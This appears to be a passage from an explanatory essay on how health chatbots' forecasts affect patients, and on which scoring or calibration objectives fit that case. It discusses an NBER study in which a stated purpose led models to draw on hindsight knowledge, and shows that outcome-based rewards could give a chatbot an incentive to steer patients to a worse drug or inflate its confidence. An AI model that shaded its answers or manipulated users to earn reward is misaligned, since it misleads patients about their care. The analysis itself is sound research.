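Chatbots are now a common source of health information in the United States. KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026) reports that 32% of adults had used one this way in the past year. A later KFF poll (2026) found that 29% did so at least monthly, up from about 17% two years earlier.

The most direct evidence on whether people follow chatbots' health advice is a small survey by Yun and Bickmore (2025), *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, which questioned 297 people from several countries in May 2024. Of the 63 who had used chatbots for health information, 30 had followed the advice and 12 had checked it elsewhere. With so few people, the true share who follow such advice could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 60%. People were more likely to follow advice from search engines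 and health websites than from chatbots, and more likely to check it.

Gallup surveyed a larger sample of more than 5,500 US adults between October and December 2025, according to HealthDay's *One in Four Use AI for Health Information* (2026). Among those who had used AI for health information in the past 30 days, 14% said they had skipped a visit to a healthcare provider because of it. The question, published in West Health-Gallup's *Avoided healthcare visit due to AI-generated healthcare information (last 30 days)*, specified a provider "you otherwise would have seen", so respondents had to judge what the AI had changed. KFF found that 42% of people who asked AI about their physical health didn't see a clinician afterwards, according to Medical Economics' *1 in 3 adults now turn to AI for health advice* (2026), but many of them may never have intended to, so this figure doesn't measure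 how many people skipped a visit because of AI.

People can act on a chatbot's advice without fully trusting it. PBS reports that about a third of recent users in the Gallup survey trusted AI health information, while 34% distrusted it. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Yam, 2026) reports that, in a Pew survey of 3,488 adults, nearly all those who use chatbots for health find the information helpful.

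All these figures are self-reported, and the questions about following advice didn't cover how confident the chatbot had sounded. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes an experiment in which people who had talked to an AI for 20 minutes later reported following its advice on health, careers and relationships. In another experiment, people seldom adopted moral advice that came with a bad justification. So chatbot advice changes what some people do, but it is still unknown whether "90% sure" changes a real medical decision more than "60% sure" does.

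### Telling a model what its answer is for

A chatbot may also respond to information about the user's plans. In *Seeing the Goal, Missing the Truth*, a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, Cao, Jiang and Xu (2026) tested whether a model's output changes when the prompt includes the output's intended use. They gave GPT-4o-mini transcripts of calls in which large American companies discuss their earnings with investors, and asked for a score from −1 to 1 for how positive the business sentiment was. In half of the runs, they added one sentence saying that the score would help predict the company's stock return for a given month, and kept the transcript and the rest of the prompt the same.

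To compare the scores, they calculated the monthly return from buying the fifth of companies with the highest scores and selling the fifth with the lowest. For months before October 2023, when the model's knowledge ends, the return was 1.55% with the extra sentence and 1.07% without it. For later months, the returns were almost the same, at 2.27% and 2.24%. The extra sentence seems to have led the model to use what it already knew about events after each transcript, since an advantage from reading the transcripts more carefully should have continued past October 2023.

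An example from GPT-5, which shows some of its reasoning, supports this explanation. When asked to score First Republic Bank for April 2023, GPT-5 gave 0.3 without the extra sentence. With the sentence, it wrote that the bank would fail on 1 May and gave −0.55.

Avoiding any mention of the purpose may not be enough, because a single earlier exchange about whether sentiment predicts stock returns had nearly the same effect as the explicit sentence. Telling the model to check its reasoning for hindsight reduced the effect by about 45%. The main pattern also appeared with Google's Gemini 2.5. However, the two periods were only 21 and 15 months long.

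The experiment shows that a stated purpose can change a number that should depend only on the text. It doesn't show that a chatbot would change its confidence for a patient who says "I'll stop my tablets if you're sure". The model can't recall what will happen to that patient, so the mechanism that Cao and colleagues found wouldn't apply. But they attribute the effect to training that rewards replies for serving the user's apparent purpose, and such training might also affect the chatbot's confidence in the patient's case. They didn't test that explanation directly.

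### Training on what happens to users

A developer could score a chatbot's replies against what happens to users instead of an answer key, for example by asking users a month later whether a treatment had worked. No model in these papers was trained this way. The reward formula shows which replies would earn the most, but it is conjecture that a real chatbot would learn to give them.

The chatbot's incentives would depend heavily on what counts as success. The reward y − (q − y)² is twice the payment in Oesterheld and Conitzer's scheme for an adviser who recommends a treatment. If y is 1 when the patient recovers, the chatbot therefore has the same incentive as that adviser to recommend the better treatment and honestly report that treatment's chance of success.

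But in current training, y is 1 when the model's answer is correct. A developer who kept that definition would reward the chatbot whenever its prediction came true. Suppose, as before, that drug A cures 50% of patients and drug B cures 25%. The prediction "drug B won't cure you" comes true 75% of the time and, with honest confidence, earns 0.56 on average. No honest prediction about drug A earns more than 0.25 on average, so the chatbot would gain by steering patients towards the worse drug. Training with an answer key creates no such incentive, because the model's reply can't change which question it faces.

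Even a reward for recovery could encourage exaggeration if confidence affects the outcome. Suppose people do their back exercises more regularly when they expect them to work, so that the chance of relief is 0.4 + 0.2q, where q is the forecast chance. The self-consistent forecast is 50%, but the forecast with the highest expected reward is 67%, which raises the true chance only to about 53%. Three more people in every hundred would get relief, but someone choosing between exercises and surgery would be relying on a figure that was 13 points too high. Damani and colleagues use a policy-gradient method, which could reinforce this exaggeration, as in the bank-run example.

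Another form of reinforcement learning might avoid this. *Narrow Decision Models* describes a method in which the model gives each option a probability and picks one at random according to those probabilities. The reward is 1 minus the chosen option's probability if the choice is right, and minus that probability if it is wrong. On average, this changes the probabilities as ordinary training on the Brier loss would, with the outcome treated as fixed, so in the exercise example the model would settle at 50%. The paper recommends reinforcement learning when only the chosen action's result is visible, as when a message goes to one department and nobody learns whether another would have handled it better. It doesn't cover users who react to the probabilities.

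Collecting the outcomes would be hard under either method. Damani and colleagues could check 32 replies to the same question against one answer key, but a patient can act on only one reply and may take months to learn the result. The users who report back may also be unrepresentative. Someone who skipped an appointment on a chatbot's advice and became seriously ill might never return to the conversation, and the model could then learn that skipping appointments is safe.

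## One patient's question answered under each objective

In this invented case, a woman recovering from a broken hip asks a chatbot whether she will be walking unaided in six months. Her physiotherapist has given her exercises, but she will do them only if she hears that her chance is at least 50%. She has a 70% chance with the exercises and a 10% chance without them.

Two forecasts are self-consistent. If the chatbot forecasts a 10% chance of walking, she skips the exercises and her chance is 10%. If it forecasts 70%, she does them and her chance is 70%. An auditor who followed a hundred such patients would find either forecast calibrated, but 10 patients would be walking after the first forecast and 70 after the second.

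### Scoring and retraining

The Brier loss favours the answer that is worse for her. The expected loss is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for a correct forecast of 10% and 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for a correct forecast of 70%. No other forecast has an expected loss below 0.09, so an adviser that minimises expected loss will tell her 10%. In the bank-run example, such an adviser also misstated the chance. It has no reason to do so here, because a slightly higher or lower number wouldn't change what she does. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that neither performative stability nor performative optimality implies the other in general. The 10% forecast has both properties, yet 60 fewer patients in every hundred would be able to walk unaided than with the 70% forecast.

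Both answers are stable, so retraining keeps whichever one the model reaches first. Suppose the hospital trains its first model on patients who never heard a forecast. If 60% of them did the exercises, 46% of all the patients walked. New patients hear 46% and skip the exercises, so every later forecast is 10%. If 70% did the exercises instead, 52% of all the patients walked. New patients then hear 52% and do the exercises, so every later forecast is 70%.

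Calibrating the chatbot more carefully wouldn't change which of the two answers it gives. Perdomo proves that if a forecaster passes calibration tests built from a set of rival forecasting rules, it is also stable relative to those rivals, meaning that none of them can score better on the outcomes that followed its forecasts. This holds under a proper scoring rule because passing the tests means that the outcomes look as if they came from the forecaster's own probabilities. Even a rival that would have got more patients walking, had it been used instead, can't score better on those outcomes.

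As in the Covid example, a coarse enough test would also pass a random mixture of two wrong forecasts. The chatbot could tell a random two thirds of patients 50% and the rest 49.9%. Then 70% of the first group and 10% of the second would walk, which makes 50% overall.

### Preparing for the outcome

Decision calibration requires that the loss she expects after hearing a forecast match the loss she will suffer, on average. Suppose she is deciding whether to install a stairlift. Installing one is a loss of 0.4 if she is walking, and doing without one is a loss of 0.6 if she isn't. If she hears that her chance of walking is 10%, she installs it and expects to lose 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04. If she hears 70%, she doesn't install it and expects to lose 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. Both expectations are right on average, so both answers are decision-calibrated.

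Calibration is the right requirement for decisions like this one. Gopalan and Hu prove that if users can safely take a forecaster's numbers at face value for every possible decision, the forecaster must be perfectly calibrated. Their theorem treats the outcome as fixed, which is reasonable for a decision about a stairlift.

She loses less on the stairlift after hearing 10%, because a nearly certain outcome is easier to prepare for, but that doesn't show that 10% is the better forecast for her. A developer who compared the two answers by how well patients had adapted their homes would choose the one that left most patients unable to walk unaided.

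Whether to do the exercises is a different kind of decision. Suppose the effort of doing them counts as a loss of 0.1 and not walking counts as a loss of 1. If she hears 70% and assumes that her chance of walking is the same whether or not she exercises, she expects to lose 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4 by doing the exercises and only 0.3 by skipping them. On that assumption, exercise looks like wasted effort at every forecast. In fact, she would lose 0.9 on average by skipping them. The hospital's records wouldn't show this, because every patient who hears 70% feels encouraged and does the exercises.

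### What other patients' records can reveal

The chatbot could instead tell her that her chance is 70% if she exercises and 10% if she doesn't. She would then expect to lose 0.4 by exercising and 0.9 by not exercising, and both figures would be right. The same two probabilities would help a patient with different priorities. Someone who finds the exercises so painful that doing them is a loss of 0.7 would expect to lose 1.0 by doing them and 0.9 by skipping them, and could reasonably skip them.

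The chatbot may be unable to learn both numbers. If it has always said 10%, its records contain nobody who exercised, and if it has always said 70%, they contain nobody who didn't. *2-Step Agent* (2026) shows how little can be learned from such records, using an example where the amount of treatment can vary. In one version, each unit of treatment raises the outcome by one, and earlier patients received +1 unit on average. In the other, each unit lowers the outcome by one, and earlier patients received −1 unit on average. Patients' characteristics and outcomes follow the same pattern in both versions, so the same predictor is perfectly calibrated in both.

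For the woman with the broken hip, a record showing that 70% of earlier patients walked could mean either that they all exercised and it helped, or that none exercised and exercise would have set them back.

*2-Step Agent* also shows how a calibrated forecast can mislead someone who reasons correctly from it. A decision-maker initially believes the treatment probably helps, but is wrong about how much of it earlier patients received. The forecast is higher than expected, and the only explanation consistent with that mistake is that the treatment does harm. The decision-maker therefore switches to the worse action, which lowers the expected outcome by one unit. A decision-maker who knew the correct history would choose the better action after seeing the same forecast. So "70% of patients like you walked, and all of them did the exercises" is safer than "70%", even though it leaves out what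 happens without exercise.

Random assignment would supply the missing number, and an effect this large would require few patients. Gower-Winter and Krempl's formula gives about five patients per group for the expected difference between 10% and 70% to reach statistical significance, and about ten for an 80% chance of detecting it. The hospital could randomly offer patients a supervised exercise programme, which avoids giving anyone a false forecast. If three quarters of those offered the programme exercised, and a quarter of the others did so anyway, the walking rates would be 55% and 25%. The expected difference would then need about 21 patients per group, rather than five, to reach significance. The hospital would also have to wait six months for the results.

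Smaller effects are far harder to find. Gower-Winter and Krempl knew of no dataset built to study whether predictions change outcomes, so they used records from ZOZOTOWN, a Japanese fashion website that had placed some recommended items at random positions on the page. They treated the position as the prediction and found that it affected clicks in the men's data (p = 0.014), with no sign of an effect in the women's (p = 0.87). The men's effect was so weak that tests on samples of 100,000 detected it only about half the time.

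### One predictor for users with different aims

Kim and Perdomo (2022), in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*, extended decision calibration to decisions that change the outcome. They consider a yes-or-no outcome and a limited number of decisions. The true probability of the outcome when a person with features x gets decision a is p*(x, a). The predictor must estimate this probability, as p(x, a), for every person and every decision. For the woman with the broken hip, that means one probability with exercise and one without.

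A user with loss function ℓ follows the rule f_ℓ, which picks the decision with the lowest expected loss according to p. Kim and Perdomo fix a set of loss functions and a set of benchmark rules. They call p a performative omnipredictor for these sets if, for every ℓ in the first set, f_ℓ does almost as well as the best benchmark rule for ℓ. They score each rule on the outcomes its own decisions would cause. The set of loss functions can include opposite aims, such as making an outcome as likely as possible and making it as unlikely as possible.

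Their proof resembles the no-regret argument for decision calibration, and it needs two conditions. The predicted loss of every benchmark rule h must be within ε of its real loss, and so must the predicted loss of every rule f_ℓ that the predictor itself recommends. Then

real loss of f_ℓ ≤ predicted loss of f_ℓ + ε ≤ predicted loss of h + ε ≤ real loss of h + 2ε.

The middle step holds because f_ℓ always picks the decision with the lowest predicted loss.

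Full calibration becomes as impractical with many decisions as it was with many diagnoses, since a predictor that rounds to the nearest 10% can give 161,051 different reports for five decisions. Kim and Perdomo's version of decision calibration avoids this problem by requiring the predicted frequency of the outcome to match the real one among the people for whom a user's rule picks a given decision. This requirement and a similar check on the benchmark rules together cover every user whose loss is bounded and depends only on the decision and the outcome. The known way to search for violations can still take time that grows exponentially with the number of decisions, and Kim and Perdomo leave open whether a faster one exists.

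Their learning algorithm starts with 50% for every person and decision. It looks for a rule whose predicted loss differs from its real loss by at least ε, adjusts the relevant probabilities in the right direction, and repeats. Suppose ε is 0.1, all patients are like the woman with the broken hip, and the only aim is walking. The rule "everyone exercises" has a predicted loss of 0.5 and a real loss of 0.3, so the algorithm raises the probability of walking with exercise in steps of 10 points until it reaches 70%. It lowers the probability for the other decision from 50% to 10% in the same way. This takes six corrections, and with this ε, two decisions and losses between 0 and 1, the algorithm never needs more than 200.

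### The trial behind the guarantee

To calculate real losses, the algorithm needs data from people who got their decisions at random. One trial can test many rules, because each patient's result counts towards every rule that would have made the same decision for that patient. With losses between 0 and 1 and k equally likely decisions, Kim and Perdomo show that

n ≥ 2k² log(2RM/δ) / ε²

patients are enough to estimate the losses of R rules under M aims, all to within ε, with probability 1 − δ. For two decisions, 1,000 rules, 10 aims, a tolerance of 0.1 and a probability of 95%, this is about 10,300 patients. A million rules would need only about 15,800. Checking the predictor's own recommendations takes further data, because those change with each correction.

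These numbers are much larger than the handful of patients needed to detect the effect of exercise, because the predictor has to work for many kinds of patient and many aims. Kim and Perdomo don't show how to learn such a predictor from ordinary records.

The guarantee also depends on the benchmark rules. In one of the paper's examples, the probability of the outcome is 1/2 + βxa, where x and a are each either 1 or −1. If x is the type of injury, a is exercise or rest, and β = 0.3, exercise would give patients with one type of injury an 80% chance of walking and those with the other a 20% chance. Resting would do the reverse. A standard logistic regression that adds up separate effects of injury and exercise predicts 50% for everyone, even with perfectly randomised data. This predictor would pass if the only benchmark rules were "everyone exercises" and "everyone rests", since each rule gets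 half the patients walking. It would fail if the benchmark included a rule that treats the two injuries differently.

The guarantee can also cover a hospital with a different mix of patients, such as more older patients, if developers specify the possible changes in the mix before training and similar patients respond to exercise in the same way there. It doesn't cover decisions that change people's recorded features, as in the loan simulation.

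### Who chooses the aim

Kim and Perdomo distinguish forecasting, which aims for an accurate number, from steering, which aims for a good outcome. In their framework, the "decision" can be the number the chatbot announces. If the options are 10% and 70%, a developer using the same predictor would choose 10% to minimize Brier loss and 70% to get more patients to walk. A developer who wants both could add a penalty w for each patient who doesn't walk. The expected losses are then 0.09 + 0.9w for announcing 10% and 0.21 + 0.3w for announcing 70%, so 70% is better whenever w is above 0.2.

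Developers who train a model on one fixed loss must set this balance before training, whereas an omnipredictor lets them change it without retraining. But if the decision is what number to announce, the developer sets w and the patient hears only the result. If the decision is whether to do the exercises, she can see both probabilities and weigh for herself the effort against the chance of walking. The mathematics is the same in both cases, so the developer's choice of what counts as the decision determines whether the developer's values or the patient's are applied.

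### Extensions since 2024

*From Fairness to Infinity* (2024) considers a forecaster that learns as cases arrive one at a time. The paper achieves a version of performative stability and leaves performative omniprediction in this setting as a direction for future work. The obstacle, which also makes optimality hard to verify, is that the forecaster never receives the data that other decisions would have produced.

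*Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses* (Gibbs and Tibshirani, 2025) shows how to serve many users with less data when predictions don't affect outcomes. The best predictor for a single user minimises a proper loss matched to that user's utility. Serving many users with one predictor is called omniprediction, and a common approach is to aim for multicalibration, which guarantees it. Gibbs and Tibshirani prove that multicalibration is strictly harder to achieve than omniprediction, so this approach uses more data than necessary, and they give a more direct algorithm. Their results would help patients deciding about stairlifts but not about exercises, where the prediction can affect the outcome.

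Some users want protection against a bad result more than a good average. For them, *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (Zheng and Jin, 2026) replaces each probability with a set of likely outcomes for each action. The user takes the action whose worst outcome in the set is best. The method requires that the set for whichever action the user takes contain the true outcome 90% of the time. Requiring 90% coverage for each action separately would be too weak. With two actions, each action's misses could all fall on patients for whom that action looked better, and the chosen set would then miss up to 20% of the time. In simulations and an email-marketing experiment, the method gave users higher utility than existing ones, and ignoring the effect of the action made both coverage and utility worse.

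This caution would serve the woman with the broken hip badly. Without exercise, the set {not walking} is right 90% of the time. With exercise, a 90% set has to include both outcomes, and its worst case is not walking despite the effort. Under the rule, she would therefore skip the exercises. If she accepted 70% coverage, the set with exercise would be {walking}, and under the rule she would do them.

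Prediction sets are also more fragile than calibrated probabilities when people react to a single published model. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) studies sets that remain valid once repeated retraining has settled. The amount of data needed grows by a factor of roughly 1/(1 − L)², where L measures how strongly the data shift in response to the model. That factor is 4 when L is 0.5 and 100 when L is 0.9. When L is 1 or more, no method can guarantee coverage with sets small enough to be informative. For a patient whose behaviour flips at a forecast of 50%, L would presumably be well above 1, but Perdomo's calibrated forecasts exist however abruptly people react.

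A trial's results may not carry over to later patients either. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) analyses predictions that affect the people in a sample, the wider population or both. In the worst case, people in the sample act in ways that make the predictions come true, while the wider population acts in ways that make them fail. Patients in a closely supervised pilot might exercise after hearing 70%, while later patients take the same number as a reason to relax. The paper also finds a trade-off between changing the world through predictions and learning from it. A chatbot that persuaded every patient to exercise would get the most people walking but collect no new evidence about what happens to those who don't exercise.

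### The objectives side by side

The last column gives the data needed to meet or check each objective.

| Objective | What it guarantees | What it assumes | How it fails | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proper scoring rule | Reporting one's true belief gives the best expected score | The forecast can't affect the outcome | Favours "10%" because failure is more predictable | Forecasts and outcomes |
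| Decision calibration | Users' expected losses match their real losses on average | Users' actions don't affect the outcome | Approves both answers and makes exercise look like wasted effort | Forecasts and outcomes, and a stated set of users |
| Performative stability | Retraining leaves the forecast unchanged | People keep reacting in the same way | Keeps "10%" if it came first; in other cases no stable forecast exists | Outcomes from while the forecast was in use |
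| Conditional forecasts | If correct, they stay correct whichever action the user takes | The forecast affects the outcome only through the action | Nobody can check the forecast for an action that nobody takes | Outcomes under every action, ideally assigned at random |
| Performative omniprediction | Decisions nearly as good as the best benchmark rule, for every aim in a stated set | Decisions change people's outcomes but not their features | Can be wrong for patients whom no benchmark rule singles out | A randomised trial of every decision, often with thousands of people |
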